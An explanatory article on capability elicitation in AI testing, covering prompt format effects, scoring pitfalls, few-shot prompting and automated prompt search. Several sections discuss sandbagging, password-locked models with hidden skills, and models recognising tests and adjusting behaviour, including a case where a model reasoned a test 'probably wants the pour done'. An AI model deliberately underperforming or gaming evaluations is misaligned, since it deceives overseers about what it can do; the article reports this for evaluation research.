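# Fine-tuning, prompting and sampling as ways to measure what an AI model can do

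## Capabilities a model has but does not show

Capability elicitation means trying to get the best performance out of an AI model when testing it. A language model, a program that replies to text with text, can score well or badly on the same test depending on how the tester words the questions, how long the model is allowed to work on them, and whether the tester first trains it on similar ones. Developers, academic researchers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all use elicitation. It is most urgent when they want to know whether a model could help with something dangerous.

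Changing only the prompt can greatly change how well a model performs. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was given a list of fifty names and asked for the twenty-fifth. The model answered correctly 21.33% of the time when the prompt appeared once, and 97.33% of the time when the whole prompt, including both the list and the question, appeared twice.

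Repeating the prompt probably helps because each word can draw only on the words before it. When the model first processes the names, it has no information about which one the question is about. In the second copy, every name comes after the question. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so the added length alone does not explain the gain. The researchers designed the name task to highlight the effect, so the size of the gain there is not typical. But across seven models and a mix of standard and custom benchmarks, repetition brought a statistically significant gain in 47 of 70 comparisons and a significant loss in none. When the researchers told the models to think step by step, most of the advantage disappeared (5 wins, 1 loss, 22 ties), probably because models often begin their reasoning by restating the question.

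A tester who had stopped at the first prompt would have reported a model that cannot count along a list.

### How a language model produces an answer

Language models work by next-token prediction: given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Sampling means drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how far the draw strays from the favourite. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the token's probability is

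$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

so with $T$ near zero the top-scoring token almost always wins, and at higher values unlikely tokens get in more often. The prompt is the text the model starts from, including any instructions and examples as well as the question.

Pretraining sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, by having it predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on worked examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use both methods to build products, but testers can also use them to find out what a model can do.

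### What counts as a capability

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gives the usual definition of a capability evaluation, which is a test of whether a model could do a task if it were trying to. An alignment evaluation, in his terms, tests when the model would try. Whether a model could copy itself to new computers and keep running there is a capability question, while whether it would ever try to talk people out of shutting it down is an alignment question. "Trying" is shorthand here and doesn't depend on a theory of machine intention. If a model answers an algebra problem with a joke, the tester learns something about how it tends to behave but very little about whether it can do algebra.

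More recent work calls the habits propensities, which have to be measured differently from capabilities. A model with a higher capability is more likely to pass any given item. For propensities, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) instead gives each item an interval, and the model should pass if its propensity falls inside it. On an item about risk aversion, a model can fail by being too cautious or too bold.

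Saying that a model could do a task if it tried doesn't specify what a tester may do to make it try. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), a study of models with deliberately concealed skills, informally defines three terms that much later work relies on. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt. The capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor who doesn't know which prompt that is, so the same capability can be hidden from an outside auditor but known to the company that found the prompt.

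The hardest part of the definition to apply is the word "reasonable", which means that the prompt must not itself supply the capability. If the task is to translate single words from French to English, the prompt may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary, because a model that knows no French could then look the words up. Prompt repetition is clearly reasonable, since the second copy adds no information. A prompt with a ten-step recipe for solving the problem is harder to classify, and the definition gives no sharp boundary.

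Greenblatt and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition leaves out capabilities "that fine-tuning could easily elicit". It covers only what someone could exploit through prompts. People who hold a model's weights, or who can pay to fine-tune it, can elicit more. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) brings it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

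Allowing fine-tuning makes more models count as capable, but it also brings back the dictionary problem. Training a model on ten thousand French words with their translations gives it a dictionary, much as putting one in the prompt would. The broader definition therefore needs a limit on training to match the limit on prompts, and whether a model already has a capability becomes partly a matter of degree. A model that translates well after training on four examples very probably knew French already, but after ten thousand examples nobody can tell from the score alone whether it did.

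Testers mostly use the broad sense all the same. Elicitation is any procedure applied to a model to bring out the best performance it can reach on a task, fine-tuning included, and a latent capability is one that the model has but does not show under ordinary testing. In symbols, let $S(M,e)$ be the score of model $M$ under procedure $e$, let $e_0$ be ordinary testing, and let $E$ be the set of procedures that count as fair. Then

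$$\text{capability} = \max_{e \in E} S(M,e), \qquad \text{elicitation gap} = S(M,e) - S(M,e_0).$$

Flash-Lite's gap on the list of names is 76 percentage points under prompt repetition. Adding fine-tuning to $E$ can raise the maximum but never lower it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would. AISI says the purpose of elicitation is to "unlock or enhance" a model's abilities, and its techniques include giving the model a command line or internet access. Some of these techniques therefore measure the model together with its tools, which may be what a tester of real-world risk wants to measure.

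### Why models underperform

The most ordinary reason a model does not show a capability is the format of the question. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared a direct measure of chat models' implicit grammatical knowledge with their accuracy when asked about grammar through the chat interface, in 101 languages. The direct measure was higher for most combinations of language and model size. Base models also showed a gap, so chat training cannot fully explain it. Wording has a similar effect. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared how many questions a model answers correctly under at least one phrasing with how many it answers correctly under every phrasing. The gap was widest for models of middling ability and still visible in strong ones. Some of this gap must be luck, since each new phrasing gives a model that is guessing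 another chance to be right.

Sometimes a bug in the tester's software hides a capability. The elicitation guidelines from METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, list agent code that cuts off the task instructions and automatic scoring that is incorrect.

A subtler cause is pretraining, which trains a model to produce the likely continuation of a text. For most text, that continuation is not expert work, so a prompt that reads like a beginner's forum post may get a beginner's answer. Greenblatt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. This is consistent with the pretraining explanation, though training a model to please its users could produce the same result.

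Refusal is easier to spot. Besides ethical refusals, METR lists mistaken ones, where a model with a working browser says it cannot use the internet, and cases where the model does part of the task and suggests that someone else finish it.

A model may also fail a task because its token limit is too low. It does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a hard problem may need pages of written working, and an agent (a model that acts in repeated steps, using tools) may need millions of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured the length of cybersecurity task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, this time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversation, every model's score levelled off within its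 usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work.

A model can also fail by chance at a task it is able to do. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of five, it will fail a single-attempt test four times out of five. In an example protocol for testing autonomous agents, METR (2024) reported that success varied widely across repeated runs with the same agent and prompt, even at temperature zero.

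Finally, a model may do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tests for this with a method forensic psychologists use to detect feigned memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, a pure guesser averages 25 correct, give or take about four. Someone who scores 10 has very probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. When the small models in that study were told to underperform, however, they shifted towards particular answer positions and did not avoid the correct option. A score at or above chance is therefore not evidence that a model made an honest effort.

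Different causes call for different techniques.

| Cause | Techniques that address it | How they help |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar format | Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt); light fine-tuning | The model gets the expected form of an answer |
| Imitation of mediocre text | Good few-shot examples; an optimised prompt, found by automatic search; fine-tuning on expert work | Good work becomes the likely continuation |
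| Refusal | Rewording; a small amount of fine-tuning | The habit of declining weakens |
| Too little room to reason | Chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer); a larger token budget | The model gets more computation per problem |
| Unlucky samples | Best-of-N sampling (draw N answers, keep the best) | One good attempt is enough, if the selector can recognise it |
| Deliberate underperformance | I.i.d. fine-tuning (on examples from the same distribution as the test); RL fine-tuning (on the model's own scored attempts) | Training works against bad answers |

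Fine-tuning appears in four of the six rows because it changes the model's habit, whereas a prompt has to work around it. This difference is decisive against sandbagging, at least in theory. Hubinger points out that direct testing doesn't penalize a model for a wrong answer, so a model trying to deceive the tester can ignore the prompt, however it is worded. Training does penalize wrong answers, but each kind of training relies on a different assumption about how the model cannot resist it.

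Some failures should remain after all this, since models do have limits. METR suggests sorting failures by what happens when a tester tries to fix them. A spurious failure, such as a refusal or a truncated prompt, has an easy fix that works on nearly any task, and the tester should fix it or count the run as a success. A real failure, such as muddled reasoning about a difficult concept, has no obvious fix. The tester should still try to fix it on practice tasks, then count any such failures that remain on the test. Tradeoffs fall in between, because a fix that helps on one task hurts on another. For example, a model that checks every step may use up its budget before it finishes. METR offered this scheme as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation with it. A failure's category may also change over time as new fixes are found.

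### Lower bounds and upper bounds

One success under fair conditions is enough to show that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different procedure. To prove inability, a tester would have to rule out every procedure in $E$, including prompts that nobody has thought of, so a measured score is a lower bound on the maximum.

How far a measured score falls below a model's maximum can depend on who runs the test. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* compares results on a subset of *RE-Bench*, a set of AI research engineering tasks. Anthropic obtained 0.21 from its model Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from the newer Sonnet 3.7, but METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers' results for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's results for the two models. These figures are hand-picked, and the comparison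 does not isolate what METR did differently, but they suggest that the 0.24 depends on how Anthropic ran the test as well as on what Sonnet 3.7 can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) treats the form of access, the temperature, the tools and the token budget as part of what an evaluation has to specify.

A model can score above its real ability if it has memorised the answers or guesses luckily on a short test, so a score supports a lower bound on ability only once the tester has dealt with both problems. METR advises testers to look for them, for instance by checking whether a model succeeds on very hard tasks while failing easier ones.

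For many purposes a lower bound is enough. A company that wants a model to sort its invoices can stop looking once it finds a prompt that works. Safety testing, by contrast, needs an upper bound, because a developer who releases a model on the ground that it cannot help build a weapon is making a claim about every user and every method. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), precautions must go beyond the capabilities that testers have demonstrated, but the tests do not show how far beyond. To rule out misuse, the testers would have to be better than the attackers at finding ways to exploit the model.

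Instead of establishing a true upper bound, testers argue that they have put enough effort into elicitation. METR considers elicitation adequate if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve on the result. Its protocol then adds a safety margin for future enhancements, and METR (2024) ran preliminary experiments on agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to estimate how large the margin should be. The protocol also proposed a deliberately cautious threshold of one hour, below which a model's time horizon made catastrophic risk from its autonomous use seem unlikely. AISI computes its time horizon differently and on other tasks, so the two numbers are not interchangeable. But on AISI's measure, the model with the 40-minute horizon would fall below a one-hour threshold and then exceed it when given twenty times as many tokens.

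The margin also depends on who will have access to the model. If users can reach it only through the company's own interface, the relevant procedures are mostly prompts, tools and repeated attempts. If the company publishes the weights, or someone steals them, fine-tuning belongs in $E$ however the testers define capability.

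## Testing a model as it is, without fine-tuning

Direct evaluation means testing a model without first training it on the task. The tester gives the model questions and scores its replies. This costs little and requires no access to the weights. But the score also depends on several pieces of the tester's software, any of which can cause the model to be marked wrong on a question it is able to answer.

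### From question to score

Errors in a test question can lower a model's score. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) documents subtle errors in the German translation of a mathematics benchmark that change the answer a model gives. A model that correctly solves the German problem is then marked against the answer to a different problem.

Evaluators put each question inside a template, which is fixed text with instructions for the model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, compares four templates in *Why benchmarking is hard*. The templates are for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Two include an instruction to think step by step, and three specify how to state the final answer. The default temperatures range from 0 to 1. A model that reasons only when instructed to will answer fewer questions correctly under the two templates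 that lack the step-by-step instruction.

The tester can then get an answer in two ways. In probability scoring, the model writes nothing. The tester computes how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the prompt. If $q$ is the prompt and option $a$ consists of the tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, a common version is

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

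and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Dividing by $n$ keeps long options from losing merely because they contain more tokens. The method works even on a base model that would never reply with a tidy letter. But it leaves no room for written working, and a model that would have put the right answer in other words gets no credit for them.

The alternative is generation, where the model writes a reply, but the reply may be cut off or fail to arrive. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes an inherited protocol that required the answer inside a box and cut the model off after 50 tokens. The researchers suspected that the prompt was a problem and tried six wordings on six models. A prompt with one solved example gave the highest accuracy for four of them. Much larger token limits can also be too small. According to Epoch AI,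 the open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens per reply for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, and some of the companies that host it allow fewer. Other hosts returned empty replies or rejected requests because too many arrived at once. If the scoring software records these failures as wrong answers, the model's score falls for reasons unrelated to its ability to answer science questions.

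Next, a program has to find the answer in the reply, usually by searching for a pattern such as "answer is (C)". In *ABCD* (2026), the main search pattern for one benchmark matched over 95% of replies from most models but only 70–80% from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting slips such as missing spaces. The failure rate can also vary between tests for the same model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern matching failed on 0.1% of Llama-3 8B's replies to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on 25.2% of its replies to GPQA. Some of those unreadable replies were wrong anyway. *CombEval* (Zhou, Kuželka and colleagues, 2026), a test of counting problems, follows a common rule and marks every failed extraction as an error, so readers can't tell from its accuracy figures alone how many answers were wrong and how many were unreadable. Number formats can also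 cause errors. One extraction script that *Mind the Gap... or Not?* examines treats every full stop as a decimal point, so it would read the German "1.000", meaning one thousand, as 1.

The last step is grading, where a strict string comparison rejects "0.5" if the answer key has "1/2". For code, the grader runs tests, which can require things the question didn't mention. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on training a new base model, describes a coding task whose instructions specified only the desired behaviour but whose test required a particular function name, so the test rejected valid programs. Some benchmarks use a second language model as the grader, and Epoch AI warns that which model is used can noticeably change the score.

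### How much the format matters

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model's score changes when the prompt's format changes but its meaning doesn't. They varied details such as capitals, spacing and separators, and defined the spread as the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. With ten formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread they found was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Changing the format could also reverse which of two models scored higher. If one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points under another.

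Changing a single character in a prompt can have a large effect on scores. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 different characters as the separator between the solved examples in a prompt, and changed nothing else. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, varied by 18 to 29 points for three small open models and by 46 points for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure depends heavily on the question mark, which gave an accuracy of 33%, while the average across all 30 characters was 69%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. The gap between the best and worst scores depends only on the two extremes, so it tends to grow as the tester tries more formats, and it overstates the error to expect from an ordinary choice.

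Accuracy sometimes varies between prompts by more than a model's lack of ability can explain. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports a 92-point spread between the best and worst prompts for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. The worst prompt must therefore have scored below 9%, when random guessing would get about half right. Either the scorer could not parse the replies or the model was consistently swapping the labels.

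Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity. They ran seven models through twelve templates and scored the results both by conventional rules and with a language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, the conventional accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25%, about what guessing would give, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) reports similar evidence from 140,000 replies by four models, in which differences in accuracy between formats largely followed differences in how often the software could parse the answer.

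For multiple-choice questions, however, *Flaw or Artifact?* compared conventional probability scoring with a judge that read generated replies, so part of the improvement may come from letting the model write its answers rather than from the change in scoring. Individual answers can also change while the average stays stable. Human annotators checked replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and their verdict was the same across all twelve templates for only 73% of the questions. On the rest, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others, but these differences mostly cancelled out in the average. Su and colleagues found that good separators increased the model's attention to the relevant parts of the examples, which is some evidence that the prompt's format also has an effect inside the model.

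Stronger models appear less sensitive to prompt wording, at least on short questions. Zhou and colleagues found that rewording their counting problems caused some fluctuation in weaker models, while GPT-5.5 was more robust. Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%, but it saw the same range when it repeated one set-up unchanged. *Same Question, Different Answers* still found that paraphrasing mathematics problems lowered the scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 20B by about one to five points. These are not the newest models, but a drop of that size can change the order of a close ranking.

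For agents, the larger risk now is the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and runs its actions. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Taking the best of several protocols

A tester who distrusts any single format can run several and keep the highest score. The developers of 801-30B, a base model released in November 2026, did this throughout pretraining, and *No Second Run* calls the method max-over-protocols evaluation. A protocol combines four choices: probability scoring or generation, the number of solved examples in the prompt, the required form of the final answer, and the rule for matching it. For multiple-choice benchmarks, the options included probability scoring, a few-shot prompt with five solved examples,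 and zero-shot prompts, which contain none. For code, the model might continue a bare function heading or write the whole function from an instruction.

The same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) got different scores on the same benchmark under different protocols. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, the order of the protocols also changed as pretraining went on. A developer who had fixed one protocol at the start could have mistaken a change in how well the model handled that format for a change in programming skill. The developers instead took, for each benchmark $B$ and checkpoint $M$,

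$$\hat{C}(M,B) = \max_{p \in P} S(M,B,p)$$

where $P$ is the set of available protocols and $S$ is the score. This applies the definition of capability as a maximum, with a short list of prompts and scoring rules standing in for every fair procedure. It suits base models particularly well, because nobody has yet trained them to follow instructions about how to answer.

The list of protocols may still omit the one that suits the model best. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also biases the estimate upwards. The result mixes different abilities, since picking the right option by probability is a different task from producing the answer.

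Comparisons between models can also be unfair if some models get more attempts than others. In the report's main table of base models, Gemma-4-26B-A4B's score is its best from several prompts and protocols, while the other six models get one default protocol per benchmark. The developers explain that Gemma followed instructions poorly, which made its results especially sensitive to the set-up. Gemma still came last, with an average of 55.7% against 73.1% for 801-30B, so the extra attempts did not lift it above any other model. But the table does not show how much the other models would have gained from the same search. A fair comparison would give every model the same list of protocols and the same number of attempts.

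### Whether the model is gaming the test

All these repairs assume that the model is giving its best answer. Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* treats this as the key assumption of direct evaluation, because the results are trustworthy only if the model is not gaming the test, and no training penalises it for deliberately answering wrongly. Additional direct tests cannot show whether the assumption holds, since a model that games one test could game those too. The tester needs some independent reason to believe that the model is giving its best answer.

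To game only the tests, a model must tell them from real use, and Hubinger argues that the model has the advantage here. Some evidence is easy to check but practically impossible to fake. His example, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is the factorisation of RSA-2048. Testers cannot factor a number this large, but anyone given the factors could check them by multiplying. A model could assume that everything is a test until it sees evidence of this kind, so testers cannot guarantee that their tests will pass for real use. However, a model that hid a capability this way would also have to hide it from almost every real user, since they don't supply such proof either.

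Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 records of interactions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They measured success as the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each closed model family the newest member did best. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on how often models would notice unprompted, since a model that fails when asked is unlikely to succeed when nobody asks. This assumes that the models answered honestly, but a model could sandbag this test too, and the researchers did not check for that.

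Models show signs of recognizing a test less often when they aren't asked directly, and the rate depends on the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations with Claude. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, the visible reasoning suggested suspicion in 19% of hazardous episodes that called for a single reply and 6% of those where the model acted step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models in its own tests very rarely wrote that they might be being tested, but notes that a model may notice a test without writing it down.

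Noticing a test lowers a model's capability score only if the model also aims for a low score and can produce one convincingly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and another that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. In *SayDo*, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct behaviour, then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did act unsafely less often when it suspected a test, in 24% of episodes against 39%. But the episodes in which it suspected a test may have differed in other ways, and safer behaviour doesn't show that a model is hiding a skill.

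A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its score. Li and colleagues list cheating, where a model exploits this awareness, alongside sandbagging. Once the tester has ruled out cheating, the assumption that the model is not gaming the test matters mainly for low scores.

### Performance as deployed

Direct evaluation is best for measuring how well a model will work for the people who use it. The tester copies the conditions of use, including the prompt, the tools and the token limit. Some of the losses described above then count as real failures. For example, if a company's software can read only one data format and the model replies in prose, the customer doesn't get the answer.

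The hosting service is another of those conditions. Epoch AI found that the same open model scored differently depending on which company ran it, and the effect was worse for newer models. The developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 percentage points lower on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through the standard programming interface than through MiniMax's own. The lower score is an error to correct when testing what the model can do, but it is the relevant result for a business that uses the standard interface.

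## Few-shot prompts and optimised prompts

A tester who wants to know the most a model can do, not just how it performs for customers, can start by changing the prompt, which requires no access to the weights. Few-shot prompting adds solved examples of the task to the prompt. A program can also search for a better prompt by trying many candidates on practice questions and keeping the one that scores best, but this takes more compute.

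### What solved examples convey

A few-shot prompt for sorting restaurant reviews might look like this:

```
Review: The soup was cold. Sentiment: Negative
Review: We will be back next week. Sentiment: Positive
Review: The waiter forgot us twice. Sentiment:
```

The model continues the text, and the most likely continuation is one of the two labels. Its weights don't change, so whatever it picks up from the examples is gone when the next prompt starts. Researchers call this in-context learning.

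The examples show the model the format (one word after "Sentiment:"), the labels (Positive and Negative, with no Neutral) and the kind of input to expect. They also convey the task itself, since the prompt contains no instruction to judge mood. Examples can also teach the model something new, such as a company's own rule for which complaints count as urgent, which it can learn only from the prompt.

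Often, though, the examples only identify the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a prompt that lists English words with their French translations, such as "la mer" for the sea, and ends with cheese, for which the model should supply "fromage". None of the examples contains the French for cheese, so a model that answers correctly had already learned the word in training. The prompt therefore passes the test of reasonableness that ruled out the dictionary.

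To find out which part of the examples matters, researchers change one part and keep the rest. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), the best-known experiment of this kind, replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, so that a positive review might be labelled Negative. Scores barely fell across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, though they should have fallen sharply if the models had been learning the task from the pairing of inputs and labels. The set of possible labels, the kind of text in the inputs and the overall format mattered more. When the models had no other way to know the possible labels, even random English words as labels worked significantly better than no labels. This suggests that the models could already do these tasks and used the examples mainly to work out the form of the answer.

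Later results suggest that correct labels can matter a lot for some models. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports scores for eleven models under settings from 0% to 100%, which appear to be the share of examples with correct answers. Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.3% at the lowest setting, 90.5% at the middle one and 99.2% at the highest. If that is what the settings mean, these results are compatible with the earlier finding, because random labels are sometimes correct and so do less damage than labels that are always wrong. The score of one small model, Gemma-4 2B, instead fell from 46.1% to 28.8%.

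Few-shot examples can raise scores substantially just by showing the model the required answer format. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024), chat models answered school mathematics problems in several sentences when the scorer required an exact match, and they needed at least four examples to use the right format consistently. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts on twelve open models, two of which never gave valid answers. With examples, Mistral 7B rose from 6.9% to 54.4% at sorting Ukrainian news into seven topics. Random guessing would have scored about 14%, so the zero-shot figure probably reflects unusable answers more than an inability to sort the news. The ten models that gave valid answers gained 24 points on average on the news task but only 3.4 on predicting the outcome of court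 cases. Ovcharov had cut the legal examples to 300 characters each, which may have removed the relevant text.

Ovcharov also tried to separate the effect of the examples' content from the effect of making the prompt longer. He replaced the examples with random text of the same length and measured how far the model's internal state moved in each case. Subtracting the movement caused by random text leaves the movement due to content, and models with more of this tended to gain more on the news task. The rank correlation was 0.65, but with only ten models this is weak evidence.

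*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested the use of new information with a task that cannot be solved from general knowledge. Fruit names label the points of a graph, and the model must name the fruit two steps to the right. With written reasoning switched off, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy when given 32 solved examples. A control condition showed that ruling out wrong answers could not explain all of the gain.

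### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) made few-shot prompting widely known. Across 42 benchmarks, its zero-shot score rose steadily with model size and its few-shot score rose faster, so bigger models gained more from the same examples. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reproduces these results.

Early models typically accepted only 2,048 tokens, enough for 5 to 100 examples, according to *Structured Prompting* (2022), which introduced a way of using 1,000. Two months later, *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (2023) tested up to 2,000 and recorded which number gave the best score on each dataset. Current models accept far longer prompts, so the number of solved examples available is now often the tighter limit. But a prompt with hundreds of examples is close to a training set and may teach the model something it did not know.

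Examples have a mixed record with reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) says that few-shot prompts degrade the performance of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, on complex tasks, and advises against them. A later version of R1 also did worse with examples on *Absurd World* (2026), a set of reasoning problems with altered real-world rules. It scored 100% without examples and 88% to 98% with them, depending on the rules. But ordinary chat models lost more, so the damage there was not specific to reasoning models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules.

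In other tests the examples made almost no difference. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) asked GPT-5 which of two research ideas would do better. Adding three examples to the prompt changed its accuracy from 61.1% to 60.4% at high reasoning effort and from 57.7% to 57.9% at low effort. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked solutions, even good ones, did little or nothing to improve strong models' results on two mathematics benchmarks.

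However, 30 examples raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 76.8% to 91.3% at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The boundary between four and five stars is a convention, which a model can learn from examples but can't work out by reasoning. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) shows a milder version of the same pattern. Four examples improved GPT-5.2's score by 0.9% at telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and by 3.9% at detecting sarcasm, where people disagree more about the right answer. Smaller models gained more. Qwen3-8B often improved by over 10%, though it lost 4.3% on one task.

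Examples seem to help most when they settle something the instructions leave open. The reported losses can also be smaller than they look. Ovcharov's clearest case of harm was Llama 3.3 70B, which dropped from 58.3% to 55.9% on the news task (from 119 to 114 correct answers out of 204) and recovered to 59.3% (121 correct) when he blocked the model's attention to the examples. A tester can run prompts both with and without examples.

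### Searching for a better prompt

Instead of writing prompts by hand, a tester can treat the prompt as something to optimise. If $M_p(x)$ is the model's answer to task $x$ under prompt $p$, and $R$ is the score, the aim is to find

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[R(M_p(x), x)\big].$$

*Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) observes that recent optimisers all share this aim and differ mainly in how they work out what to change. A common version of the procedure, which *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) follows, has five steps:

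1. Start from a simple prompt, often called the seed, and run it on a set of training tasks.
2. Give the prompt and the tasks it failed to a language model, and ask that model for revised versions.
3. Score the revisions on a separate validation set.
4. Keep the best, and repeat from the first step until the budget runs out.
5. Run the final prompt once on test questions that the search has never used.

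APE, the Automatic Prompt Engineer (2022), shows a language model some solved examples, asks it for instructions that would fit them, scores the proposals and keeps the best one. An optional stage repeats the search around good candidates, but it stopped helping after a few rounds and is off by default. OPRO, short for Optimization by Prompting (2023), gives the model earlier prompts with their scores and asks it to write a better one. Neither method tells the model how earlier prompts failed.

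DSPy is a framework for programs that call a language model in several stages, for instance once to search for documents and once to answer. Its optimisers can change the instructions and collect good few-shot examples for each stage. The best known optimiser, MIPROv2, chooses combinations of instructions and examples by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores of combinations already tried to predict which one is worth trying next.

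GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses more of the information from each failure. It picks a prompt from a pool of candidates, runs it on a small batch of tasks and saves the full record, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and messages such as compiler errors. A second model reads the record, diagnoses the problems and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a validation set and adds it to the pool.

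GEPA stands for Genetic-Pareto, and "Pareto" refers to how it chooses which prompt to revise next. It keeps every prompt that is best on at least one validation task, removes those that another prompt matches or beats on every task, and chooses at random among the rest, favouring those that lead on more tasks. Always revising the prompt with the highest average score tends to get stuck after one early success. On four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, that approach brought an average gain of 6.1 points, compared with 12.4 for GEPA's rule.

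Some of the instructions these searches find only concern formatting. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 85.2% to 90.8%. Its prompt told the model to give only the final answer after reasoning and to write exact values instead of decimals, so answers that had nearly matched the expected ones now matched. Other prompts contain advice on how to do the task. One that GEPA wrote for a question-answering system says the second search should look for whatever the first one missed, not just rephrase the question.

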